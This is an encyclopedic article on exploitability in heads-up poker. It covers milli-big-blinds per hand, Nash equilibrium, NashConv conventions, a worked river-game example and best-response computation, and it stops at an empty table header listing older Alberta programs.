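# Exploitability and milli-big-blinds per hand: measuring how close a heads-up poker strategy is to equilibrium

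## Heads-up hold'em, equilibrium and the unit of measurement

Exploitability measures how far a strategy for a two-player game falls short of perfect play. In poker, it is the average amount per hand, over both seats, that a strategy loses to an opponent who knows it completely and plays the best response. Researchers use it mostly for heads-up (two-player) poker and usually quote it in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet that opens every hand, so it sets the scale of the stakes. Match results use the same unit, so readers can easily set a win rate beside an exploitability and confuse the two.

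### The game

Nearly all of this work concerns Texas hold'em. A heads-up match is a long series of separate hands. The player in the dealer seat puts a small blind into the pot, and the other player puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards, and the first of four betting rounds, the pre-flop, begins. Three public cards then come on the flop, a fourth on the turn and a fifth on the river, with a round of betting after each deal. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. A player who faces no bet can bet or check, which means declining to bet. If nobody folds, the hand ends in a showdown, and the pot goes to the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public ones.

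The dealer acts first before the flop but last in every later round. Acting last is an advantage because the dealer sees the opponent's move before choosing. The players swap seats after each hand to even this out.

A player can lose no more in one hand than their stack, the chips in front of them. In the usual research format, the blinds are 50 and 100 chips, and both stacks return to 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, before each hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which describes a program that beat professional players, explains that this reset makes each hand an independent sample of the same game. In an ordinary cash game, the stacks change as players win and lose chips, so an average over many hands would mix deep-stacked and shallow-stacked poker.

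These rules apply to both limit and no-limit hold'em, which differ in how much a player may bet. In limit hold'em, every bet is one big blind in the first two rounds and two big blinds in the last two. Each round allows at most four bets, and the big blind counts as the first bet of the first round, so a player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum (the big blind, or the size of the previous bet or raise) up to their entire stack.

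That difference has an enormous effect on the size of the game. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts the decision points in each game, meaning the distinct situations, as the acting player sees them, that require a choice. In limit hold'em, a player on the river can see 56,189,515,200 combinations of private and public cards, and 5,670 betting sequences can lead to a river decision. Multiplying these gives about 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, and the three earlier rounds add less than one per cent. Treating hands that differ only in the names of the suits as the same reduces the total to 1.38 × 10^13.

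This kind of multiplication doesn't work for no-limit, because the bets available to a player depend on how many chips went in on earlier rounds. Johanson instead wrote a program that counts the betting sequences leading to each combination of remaining stack and bet faced. For the 50–100 game with 20,000-chip stacks, it ran for nearly two days and produced a count of about 6.4 × 10^161.

An earlier competition format had blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400, which is also 200 big blinds, but that game has only about 1.4 × 10^48 decision points. The newer game is larger only because it divides the same stack into smaller units. Johanson doubted that an agent gains much by distinguishing a $101 bet from a $99 bet out of a $20,000 stack, so the exponent of 161 overstates how much harder the newer game is to play well. Both versions are still far too large for the methods that work on limit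 hold'em.

### Hidden information and equilibrium

Hold'em players, unlike chess players, cannot see the whole position. On the river, a player sees seven cards, and the opponent could hold any of 990 two-card hands. These 990 situations form one information set, or informally a "decision point", which contains all the game situations that a player cannot tell apart given their own cards and the public history. A strategy assigns probabilities to the legal actions at each information set, so the probabilities must be the same in all 990 situations.

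Those probabilities matter because predictable betting reveals a player's cards. Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck, is small enough to show how. Each player antes one chip and receives a jack, queen or king, then there is one round of betting with a single one-chip bet. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) uses the game to illustrate information sets, since a player holding the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Suppose a player bets only with the king. An opponent with the queen will then fold to every bet, and the player wins nothing extra with the king. If the player also bets every jack, an opponent with the queen should always call, and the bluffs lose money. The player can avoid both problems by bluffing with the jack only some of the time, at random. A strategy that randomises like this is called a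 mixed strategy.

Heads-up poker is also zero-sum, at least in the research versions, where no casino takes a cut, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A game can have many equilibria, and Kuhn poker has infinitely many. The player who acts first can bluff with the jack anywhere from never to a third of the time, as long as the betting with the king and the calling with the queen change to match. Each bluffing frequency gives a different equilibrium, but the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in all of them.

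This holds beyond the toy game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a single value. Etessami's Edinburgh lecture notes, *2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (2026), derive the result from the definition of equilibrium. Suppose some equilibrium gives the first player a payoff of v.

- The second player cannot gain by switching, so the first player's strategy secures at least v against every possible reply.
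- The first player cannot gain by switching either, so the second player's strategy never concedes more than v.

Now suppose that another equilibrium gives the first player a value w greater than v. The first player's strategy from that equilibrium guarantees at least w against any strategy, including the second player's strategy from the original equilibrium. But that second-player strategy limits the first player to at most v, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the players' roles swapped rules out a w smaller than v.

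A further consequence is that equilibria are interchangeable. Rubinstein (2005), in *Zero Sum Games*, shows that if two pairs of strategies are both equilibria, then one player's strategy from the first pair and the other player's strategy from the second also form an equilibrium. We can therefore speak of "an equilibrium strategy" for one seat without specifying the opponent's strategy. This can fail with three players. In three-player Kuhn poker, one player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other by changing a single probability, while all three remain in equilibrium. Much of exploitability's simplicity as a measure depends on the game having only two players.

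Each seat has its own value, which need not be zero. Bowling and colleagues calculated that in limit hold'em the dealer wins between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per hand when both players play perfectly. The other seat loses the same amount, so two perfect players who alternate seats break even in the long run.

The strategies that achieve the game's value are hard to compute. The textbook method writes the game as a table with a row for each complete plan that never randomises. Leduc hold'em, another small game used in research, has only six cards and 288 information sets, but Bowling and colleagues put the number of such plans at over 10^86. Most poker solvers avoid the table by using counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a family of iterative algorithms that work on each information set separately.

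### Abstraction and subgames

Even CFR cannot solve full-size no-limit hold'em, so for many years the standard approach was abstraction, which means solving a smaller version of the game and using the resulting strategy in the real one. Information abstraction puts similar hands into the same bucket. Once the five public cards are out, a player can hold any of 1,081 two-card hands, and Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, tried grouping them into 20, 50 or 200 buckets. With hands grouped by their chance of winning a showdown, the solved strategies had exploitabilities of 0.53%, 0.33% and 0.19% of the pot. The loss arises in the full game because the strategy has to play every hand in a bucket the same way. For example, on a board with three hearts, the ace of hearts and a black two is a weak hand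 by showdown strength, but it guarantees that the opponent does not have the ace-high flush. That makes it a better bluffing hand than others of the same strength, and grouping by strength alone ignores the difference. Action abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, so the program has to treat any other bet as one of those. Moravčík and colleagues estimate that the two methods together reduce no-limit hold'em from about 10^160 situations to about 10^14.

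A subgame is the part of the game that follows a given public situation, such as one river board with a given pot. It can't start from a single deal, the way a chess subgame starts from a single position, because the players do not know which deal they are in. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) therefore defines a subgame as a collection of game trees that includes, for every situation in it, everything that can follow and every other situation that either player could confuse with it. In practice this means fixing the public cards and the betting so far, and keeping every combination of private hands. Bowling and colleagues split limit hold'em into 110,565 subgames to spread the work over a cluster of computers. Solving a subgame on its own requires the board, the pot and each player's range, which is the probability of holding each possible hand on arrival.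 The value of a hand depends on the hands the opponent is likely to hold, so two river benchmarks with the same board but different ranges are different problems.

### The milli-big-blind

Chips are a poor measure of skill because their worth varies from table to table. As *OpenHoldem* (2020) notes, a big blind can be worth $0.01 or $1,000. Researchers therefore divide the chips won by the size of the big blind and by the number of hands, and multiply by a thousand to avoid small decimals:

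mbb/h = 1,000 × chips won ÷ (big blind × hands played)

The result is in milli-big-blinds per hand, or mbb/h. Many papers write mbb/g, for "per game", where a game is a single hand. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) equivalently describes the unit as the number of big blinds won per thousand hands. Poker players prefer big blinds per hundred hands, or bb/100, and 10 mbb/h equals 1 bb/100.

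*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests poker agents against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that plays close to equilibrium. The best language model in the March 2026 results, GPT-5.3, lost 16 bb/100 after an adjustment for luck. That is 0.16 big blinds per hand, or 160 mbb/h. With blinds of 50 and 100, it is 16 chips a hand. At that rate, a model would lose 80,000 chips, or four full stacks, over the 5,000 hands that each model played. At a $1–$2 table, the same rate would cost 32 cents a hand. The figure is 16 in both bb/100 and chips per hand only because the big blind is 100 chips, so a reader who sees an unlabelled figure from this format should check which unit it uses.

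A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/h. In the test by Provost and colleagues, an always-folding agent lost 646 mbb/h, because the figure of 750 assumes an opponent who never folds first, and a real opponent in the dealer seat sometimes folds a bad hand and loses the small blind. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 194 mbb/h. In May 2026, Li, Wang and Huang reported in *PokerSkill* that GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/h to GTO Wizard AI with an ordinary prompt, and 57 when their software gave it expert-written advice for each situation.

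| Player | Opponent | mbb/h | bb/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds every hand | Anyone who never folds first | −750 | −75 |
| GPT-5.3 (Provost and colleagues) | GTO Wizard AI | −160 | −16 |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt (Li and colleagues) | GTO Wizard AI | −132 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert advice (Li and colleagues) | GTO Wizard AI | −57 | −5.7 |
| Strong professional, rule of thumb | Usual opposition | about +50 | about +5 |
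| GTO Wizard AI | Slumbot | +194 | +19.4 |

The figure for professionals is the least well supported in the table. Provost and colleagues say strong players win around 5 bb/100, and Moravčík and colleagues give the same rate, 50 mbb/h, as the least a professional should aim for, but neither group cites data for it. The figure also describes winnings against professionals' usual opponents, many of whom are weaker players. Nobody can expect to win 50 mbb/h against an equilibrium strategy over both seats, so the gap between +50 and −160 does not measure how much worse GPT-5.3 plays than a professional.

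Dividing winnings by the big blind and the number of hands adjusts for the stakes and the length of the match, but not for stack depth or the rules. A player can lose 200 big blinds in a single no-limit hand and at most 24 in a limit hand, so a loss of 50 mbb/h need not reflect equally bad play in the two games. Comparisons with toy games are even less reliable. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) reports that its agent won about one big blind per hand, or 1,000 mbb/h, from deliberately flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em. That is more than anyone could win from a no-limit player who folds every hand, but the two figures can't be meaningfully compared because the games are so different.

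Some results, such as Li and Huang's on abstraction, give exploitability as a fraction of the pot. Converting that fraction to milli-big-blinds requires the pot size. For example, 0.19% of the pot is 19 mbb when the pot is 10 big blinds and 76 mbb when it is 40. The converted figure is still not a rate per hand dealt, because it is the loss each time play reaches that particular river, which rarely happens in a full match.

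## What exploitability measures and what it guarantees

Exploitability is the difference between the win rate of a best response against the strategy being tested and the win rate of a best response, in the same seat, against an equilibrium strategy. An opponent playing the best response knows the strategy but can't see the hidden cards, so it can lose individual hands while beating the strategy on average.

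### Best-response value and the two seats

Call the dealer seat 1 and the big blind seat 2. A complete agent needs a strategy for each, σ₁ and σ₂. Write u₁ and u₂ for the average winnings in each seat, and v₁ and v₂ for the values of the game to each seat. Both pairs sum to zero. The best-response value against σ₁ is the most that any strategy τ₂ in seat 2 can win from it:

B(σ₁) = max over τ₂ of u₂(σ₁, τ₂)

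The exploitability of σ₁ on its own is the excess over what seat 2 is worth anyway:

ε(σ₁) = B(σ₁) − v₂

Likewise, ε(σ₂) = B(σ₂) − v₁. Neither can be negative, because an opponent can always get at least the value of their own seat. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of exactly zero.

Both formulas need the value of the game, which nobody knows for most large games. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, get around this by averaging over the seats. Since v₁ + v₂ = 0, the values cancel:

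ε(σ₁, σ₂) = [ε(σ₁) + ε(σ₂)] ÷ 2 = [B(σ₁) + B(σ₂)] ÷ 2

The averaging also removes the dealer's advantage, which is about 89 mbb/h in limit hold'em. Without the averaging, even a perfect strategy would look flawed when it plays only the big blind, because it loses that amount to a best response.

The formula is easy to test on a player who folds every hand. This player never puts in more than the blinds, so the most an opponent can win is B(σ₁) = 500 and B(σ₂) = 1,000, which average 750 mbb/h. In limit hold'em, the separate exploitabilities are about 589 for the dealer seat and 911 for the big blind, which also average 750. The average is the same in no-limit, where the dealer's advantage is different but still cancels.

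### A river call, worked through

A small game shows a subtler mistake than folding every hand. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) credits the game to Ankenman and Chen, who called it the Clairvoyance Game. On the river, the pot is 1 big blind. The bettor holds either the best possible hand or nothing, with equal probability, and knows which. The caller holds a hand that beats only a bluff. The bettor can bet 1 big blind or check, and a check leads straight to a showdown. Neither player owns the pot yet, so winning it counts as a gain of 1,000 mbb.

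Suppose the caller calls a bet with probability c. The bettor's average winnings, in big blinds, are as follows.

- With the best hand, a check wins 1. A bet wins 1 if the caller folds and 2 if the caller calls, an average of 1 + c, so betting is never worse.
- With nothing, a check wins 0. A bet wins 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls, an average of (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c. Bluffing therefore makes money only when c is below 1/2.

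A best response always bets the best hand, and bluffs only when bluffing pays:

B(c) = ½(1 + c) + ½ max(0, 1 − 2c)

This equals 1 − c/2 when c is at most 1/2, and (1 + c)/2 when c is at least 1/2. Its lowest point is 3/4, at c = 1/2. The game is therefore worth 750 mbb to the bettor, and the best calling frequency is one half. Subtracting that value gives the caller's exploitability:

ε(c) = B(c) − ¾ = ½ × |c − ½| big blinds = 500 × |c − ½| mbb

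| Caller calls | Best response with nothing | Best response wins (mbb) | Caller's exploitability (mbb) | Equilibrium bettor wins (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always bluff | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| 30% | Always bluff | 850 | 100 | 750 |
| 50% | Either | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| 70% | Never bluff | 850 | 100 | 750 |
| Always | Never bluff | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

The last column follows from the bettor's equilibrium strategy, which is to bet every best hand and bluff with a fraction b of the worthless ones. Compared with folding, calling gains 2 big blinds against a bluff (the pot of 1 plus the bettor's 1) and loses 1 against the best hand. The caller is indifferent when 2b = 1, so the bettor should bluff with half of the worthless hands. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) gives the general rule for a bettor who has n times the pot left to bet. The bettor should bet all of it with every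 best hand and with n/(1 + n) of the worthless hands, and the caller should call with probability 1/(1 + n). Both fractions are one half when n = 1.

Against a caller who calls with probability c, the equilibrium bettor wins

½(1 + c) + ½ × ½ × (1 − 2c) = ½ + c/2 + ¼ − c/2 = ¾

and c drops out. Each extra call costs the caller as much against the best hands as it saves against the bluffs. An equilibrium bettor therefore wins 750 mbb from someone who never calls, from someone who always calls and from a perfect caller. A longer match would not expose the error, because the expected result is the same in every case. Only a bettor who departs from equilibrium can collect the extra 250 mbb.

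### NashConv and the factor of two

Research software usually works with a related quantity, NashConv. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used library of games and algorithms, starts from the amount δ that each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player stands still:

δ₁ = B(σ₂) − u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

δ₂ = B(σ₁) − u₂(σ₁, σ₂)

NashConv = δ₁ + δ₂

In a two-player zero-sum game, u₁ and u₂ cancel, leaving B(σ₁) + B(σ₂), which is twice the seat-averaged exploitability. *OpenSpiel* accordingly defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) and *StratFormer* (2026) also halve the sum. But *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) calls the whole sum exploitability, so its figures are twice as large for the same strategies.

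In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues put the exploitability of always folding at 750 mbb/h and of always calling at 1,163. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, list the same two strategies at 1.50 and 2.33 big blinds per game. The results agree, because the larger figures are NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. Timbers and colleagues define exploitability as half of NashConv, but later use the word for a NashConv of 4.78 in Leduc hold'em. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), an attempt to reproduce earlier results, had to convert between the two measures before making any comparisons. When a paper doesn't give its formula, readers can check its figure for always folding, which should be 750 mbb/h if NashConv is halved and 1,500 if it isn't.

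Some papers use a third figure, the larger of the two gains instead of their sum. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) calls this exploitability, while *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) calls it the best-response gap. This figure fits the standard definition of an ε-equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching alone.

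The river game illustrates all three. Suppose the bettor bluffs with 60% of worthless hands and the caller calls 30% of the time. The bettor then wins 770 mbb. The bettor would win 850 by switching to a best response to this caller, a gain of 80. If the caller instead switched to a best response to this bettor, the bettor would win only 700, a gain of 70 for the caller.

| Measure | Result (mbb) | Used as "exploitability" by |
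|---|---|---|
| NashConv, 80 + 70 | 150 | *Last-Iterate Convergence* |
| Half of NashConv | 75 | Johanson and colleagues, *OpenSpiel*, *GPU-CFR* |
| Larger gain | 80 | Ganzfried |

With two players, the larger gain is between half of NashConv and all of it. A pair of strategies is therefore an ε-equilibrium if its exploitability is at most ε/2, as *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation* (Davis, 2015) states.

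The exploitabilities are 100 for the caller and 50 for the bettor. These differ from the gains of 80 and 70, although both pairs add up to 150. A player's gain depends partly on how the two strategies do against each other, whereas exploitability depends on one strategy alone. The averaged sum is therefore better than the larger gain for rating an agent.

River problems need one more correction. When the pot counts as a prize, the two players' winnings add up to the pot rather than zero, so the formula has to subtract the pot. *OpenSpiel* makes this correction for constant-sum games. Here the pot is 1,000 and the two best responses win 850 and 300, so exploitability is (850 + 300 − 1,000) ÷ 2 = 75. A program that left out the subtraction would report 575, and its figure would never fall below 500, even at equilibrium.

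### The guarantee

An agent with exploitability ε loses at most ε per hand on average to any opponent, provided it plays both seats equally often. This follows from the definition, since no opponent can do better than a best response. The bound holds even against opponents who have read the agent's code or who change their play during the match. At ε = 0, the agent at least breaks even on average against everyone. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, considers this the most appealing property of equilibrium play.

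If some opponent beats a fixed agent by 100 mbb/h in expectation, the agent's exploitability is at least 100 mbb/h. A win or a draw against an opponent doesn't set an upper limit on the agent's exploitability.

The guarantee concerns expected results, so a run of bad cards can still produce a large loss. It also applies only to the average over the two seats. An exploitability of 10 mbb/h could come from an extra loss of 20 mbb/h in one seat and none in the other. In limit hold'em, a player could then lose 109 mbb/h in the big blind, which is the extra 20 plus the 89 that the dealer usually wins.

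The bound also assumes a fixed strategy. Many strong programs work out their play during the hand, and that play may depend on what they computed earlier. Schmid describes a program that keeps solving the game as it plays and takes each decision from an equilibrium. It can still be highly exploitable, because the decisions may come from different equilibria and not form an equilibrium when combined. In Kuhn poker, for example, how often a player bluffs with the jack has to match how often the same player bets the king, so taking the two frequencies from different equilibria would give the wrong mixture.

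### What the figure leaves out

Exploitability bounds a strategy's expected losses but doesn't predict its winnings. Suppose the bettor in the river game bluffs with every worthless hand. This bettor would win 500 mbb against a caller who always calls, but 750 against the equilibrium caller, who calls half the time. The equilibrium strategy is safe, but it gives up 250 mbb that always calling would save. In real competition, the program PULPO won the bankroll event of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, which rewarded total winnings against the field, with an exploitability of 399 mbb/h. Johanson and colleagues measured another program from that year's competition at 135 mbb/h.

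Two strategies can be equally exploitable and still be very different. A caller who calls 30% of the time and one who calls 70% of the time both score 100 mbb, but a bettor should exploit them in opposite ways. Different strategies can even both score zero. Suppose the bettor in the river game has 2 big blinds left and may bet any amount up to that. According to the analysis in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, the caller can then call a 1-big-blind bet anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3 of the time and still score zero, because a sensible bettor would bet 2 anyway. Calling that bet 60% of the time scores zero in this version, but 50 mbb in the version with a single bet size. An exploitability figure therefore applies only to a particular set of rules, including the permitted bets.

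Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Always raising in limit hold'em has an exploitability of 3,698 mbb/h, almost five times that of always folding. But as Davis points out, anyone who doesn't fold first wins the full amount from a player who always folds, while winning the maximum from one who always raises requires the right series of actions with each hand. Subtler flaws are even harder to exploit. Johanson and colleagues' program was exploitable for 135 mbb/h, but they thought an opponent was unlikely to win at that rate without already knowing its whole strategy.

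Timbers and colleagues make the same objection using chess as an example. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is clearly better than a program that always resigns. Yet both are maximally exploitable, because a best response beats each every time. They suggest also measuring how much training a learning opponent needs to beat the agent.

The objection has less force in poker. A chess game is won, lost or drawn, so a single losing line can be enough for the worst possible score. In poker, the best response's winnings are averaged over the deals, and it cannot choose its cards, so a flaw that affects few hands usually adds little to exploitability. Exploitability still does not show whether a flaw is easy or difficult to exploit.

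### The case for the worst case

Evidence from play supports some of these doubts. Davis, Burch and Bowling note in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (2014) that less exploitable strategies sometimes do worse in one-on-one play against a variety of opponents. In his thesis, Davis cites an experiment by Waugh with Leduc hold'em strategies, each an equilibrium of a different abstraction. The correlation between exploitability and tournament rank was only 0.15 when total winnings decided the ranking, and 0.30 when the tournament repeatedly eliminated the worst performer.

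Waugh proposed a replacement called domination value, which is the most a strategy can lose, beyond the value of the game, to an opponent restricted to equilibrium strategies. Its correlations with the same two rankings were 0.84 and 0.87, a large improvement, but every competitor in the experiment was close to equilibrium in some version of the game, which favours a measure based on equilibrium opponents. In the river game, every caller has a domination value of zero, including the one who never calls. Computing domination value is also at least as hard as solving the full game.

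Davis and colleagues prefer a range of opponents between the two extremes. Their "pretty-good response" is the best reply from some limited set of strategies. The test is an ordinary match if the set contains one strategy, and it measures exploitability if the set contains every strategy. With a set in between, it measures how much a strategy loses to opponents who adapt imperfectly. This helps show how difficult a flaw is to exploit, but the result depends on which set the researcher picks.

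The main reason to keep exploitability is that it doesn't depend on a choice of opponents. Match results do, and they may not rank strategies consistently, since A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. They can also make a bad strategy look respectable. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc hold'em with a standard learning method, and it lost only 0.72 chips a game to a near-equilibrium strategy. A best response would have won an average of 2.39 chips a game, half of the agent's NashConv of 4.78. Choosing actions uniformly at random had a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than random play.

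How much the worst case matters depends on the agent's purpose. Davis argues that a player whose strategy stays private may face little risk from a perfect exploiter, and someone who only wants to win money from weak opponents can reasonably accept a higher exploitability. A solver, however, is meant to find an equilibrium, and exploitability directly measures how far its output is from one.

### Three or more players

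With more than two players, NashConv is still zero exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium, but a low value no longer limits how much a player can lose. The two-player guarantee relies on one player's loss being the other's gain, which isn't necessarily true when there is a third player.

Li and Huang give a small example in their paper on multiplayer games. Player A can do nothing or make a move, and player B can stay put or defend. Player C has no choices. If A does nothing, everyone gets zero. If A moves while B stays put, A takes one unit from B and gives it to C, so A gets zero. If A moves while B defends, A loses one unit to C and B loses nothing.

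It is an equilibrium for A to do nothing and B to stay put, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But if A moves while B stays put, B loses a unit and A's payoff stays the same. Defending would have protected B, so outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy can differ from the safest one. In a two-player zero-sum game, A would gain the unit B loses, so A would have a reason to move and the original pair of strategies would not be an equilibrium.

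Players may also pick different equilibria. Schmid illustrates this with two drivers at a crossroads, each of whom can stop or go. Suppose a driver gains 1 by going alone, loses 100 in a crash and gets 0 by stopping. In one equilibrium the first driver goes and the second stops, and in another the reverse happens. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which they go, both lose 100. The game isn't zero-sum, but it becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the drivers' total. Equilibrium also ensures only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so it offers no protection against two opponents who change together.

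The CFR algorithm converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but has no such guarantee with three players. In Ganzfried's tests on three-player Kuhn poker with a five-card deck, CFR did extremely well for the first few hundred iterations and then got significantly worse. Ganzfried's own algorithm improved more steadily, though it has no worst-case guarantee either. When it minimised the sum of the players' gains, the largest single gain was 0.0016, compared with 0.0236 when it tried to minimise the largest gain directly. A largest gain of 0.0016 means that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, but unlike two-player exploitability, it does not limit how much a player could lose if the others change theirs.

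## Exact exploitability in limit hold'em

To calculate an agent's exploitability exactly, a program has to find a best response to the agent's strategy in each seat. This is much easier than finding an equilibrium, because one player's strategy is already known. Even so, it required too much computation in limit hold'em until 2011.

### Computing a best response

The program goes through the game tree from the first deal to the endings and back. The opponent is the player with the fixed strategy, and the responder is the player looking for the best reply to it.

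1. On the way down, the program tracks how likely the opponent is to arrive with each possible hand. These reach probabilities are the chance of the deal multiplied by the probability of every action the opponent has taken so far. The responder's actions don't count, because the program has yet to choose them.
2. At each ending, the program values the responder's hands one at a time. For every hand the opponent could hold, it multiplies the responder's winnings by the reach probability, then adds up the results.
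3. On the way back up, the program adds the values together wherever the opponent acts or the dealer turns a card. Wherever the responder acts, it keeps the action with the highest value, making one choice for each information set.

The total at the top of the tree is the best-response value B. Exploitability is the average of the values from two walks, one for each seat.

In the river game with a pot of 1 big blind, suppose the bettor bets every best hand and 60% of the worthless ones. The bettor then bets the best hand with probability 0.5, bluffs with probability 0.3 and checks a worthless hand with probability 0.2. Facing a bet, the caller gets 0 by folding. Calling loses 1 to the best hand and gains 2 from a bluff, so it is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, and the caller should call. The caller also wins the pot when the bettor checks, which adds 0.2 × 1 and brings the total to 0.3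 big blinds, or 300 mbb.

The caller can't see the bettor's cards, so it has to respond the same way to a bluff and to a bet with the best hand. A program that picked the best action in each game state separately would fold to the best hand and call the bluff, which would give 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 big blinds and greatly overstate the value of the best response.

This conventional method visits every game state once. Johanson and colleagues put the number of states in limit hold'em at 9.17 × 10^17. Visiting them all at three billion states a second would take about ten years. Johanson later counted 3.16 × 10^17 states in which a player has to act and 5.37 × 10^17 in which the hand is over. Visiting all 8.5 × 10^17 would take nine years at the same speed.

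### The 2011 method

The method that Johanson and colleagues published in 2011 gives the same answer as the conventional walk with far less computation. Their main change was to walk the public tree, which branches only on the betting and the public cards. The conventional walk handles each of the responder's hands separately and looks up the opponent's strategy every time, even though that strategy can't depend on a hand the opponent can't see. The new method carries a list of reach probabilities down the public tree, one for each opponent hand, and returns a list of values, one for each responder hand. At the responder's decisions, it picks the best action for each hand.

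There are 1,326 possible two-card hands, so one set of lookups can replace as many as 1,326. Fewer lookups save time because a strategy can fill many gigabytes and may have to be stored on disk. The authors estimated that the change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

They also found a quicker way to value showdowns. On a complete board, comparing each of the responder's 1,081 possible hands with each of the opponent's takes more than a million comparisons. The cost is quadratic, so doubling the number of hands would quadruple the work. The faster method sorts the hands from weakest to strongest and works up the list. For each responder hand, two markers divide the opponent's hands into weaker, equal and stronger ones. If each player has put k big blinds into the pot, the responder's hand is worth

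k × (total reach probability of weaker hands − total reach probability of stronger hands)

The markers can only move up the list from one responder hand to the next, so one pass is enough to value every hand, and the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of hands.

The totals need a correction because the two players can't hold the same card. Suppose the responder has the ace of spades and the king of diamonds. The program subtracts the reach probabilities of all opponent hands that contain the ace of spades, then those of all hands that contain the king of diamonds. If the total included the hand with both cards, the program has subtracted its probability twice, so it adds it back once. Sorting takes slightly more than linear time, but one sort serves every betting sequence that ends on the same board. Evaluating showdowns with this method was 7.7 times faster.

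Merging equivalent suits reduces the number of boards to evaluate. A flop of three hearts plays the same as a flop of the same three ranks in spades, so the program evaluates one and weights it by the number of equivalent flops. This leaves 1,755 of the 22,100 possible flops and makes the whole public tree 21.5 times smaller. The shortcut is exact only if the strategy under test also plays equivalent hands identically.

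Finally, the computation is split at the flop. Seven pre-flop betting sequences lead to a flop, so 1,755 flops and two seats give 24,570 subgames. Each can run on its own processor because the only information it needs from the rest of the game is the opponent's reach probabilities, which come from the fixed strategy. A subgame took 4.5 minutes on average, for a total of 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

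The results matched the few figures available from other sources. The program gave the expected 750 mbb/h for always folding, and its 3,698 mbb/h for always raising matched a figure posted by a member of a poker forum in 2007. The method requires an agent that can supply its strategy quickly, so it is impractical for PsOpti4, a program from 2003 that acts too slowly.

Computing exact exploitability in smaller games no longer requires a cluster. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) comes with a library that computes it for five benchmark games on ordinary computers, using a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the game trees.

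### Past competition programs

Until 2011, researchers judged limit hold'em programs mainly by match results. Newer programs beat older ones, but nobody knew whether they were getting closer to equilibrium. With the help of other teams, Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven entrants from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table compares the entrants' exploitability with their results against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program.

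| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper finished first despite being more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. PULPO was more exploitable than GS6.IRO but lost to Rockhopper at only a quarter of GS6.IRO's rate. Littlerock, the most exploitable program, had the worst result, so exploitability and match results are not completely unrelated. In *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, Johanson (2016) adds that Hyperborean.IRO beat PULPO by 2 ± 4 mbb/h, which is within the margin of error even though PULPO was almost three times as exploitable.

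The two measures agreed better in 2012. Slumbot was the least exploitable of the four entrants that Johanson measured that year, at 91 mbb/h, and it won both competition events. But ZBot and Littlerock lost to Slumbot at similar rates, 21 ± 4 and 18 ± 3 mbb/h, although ZBot was exploitable for 249 mbb/h and Littlerock for 324.

Bowling and colleagues later played the University of Alberta's older programs against Cepheus, their near-equilibrium program from 2014. They dealt each of a million hands twice with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

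| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
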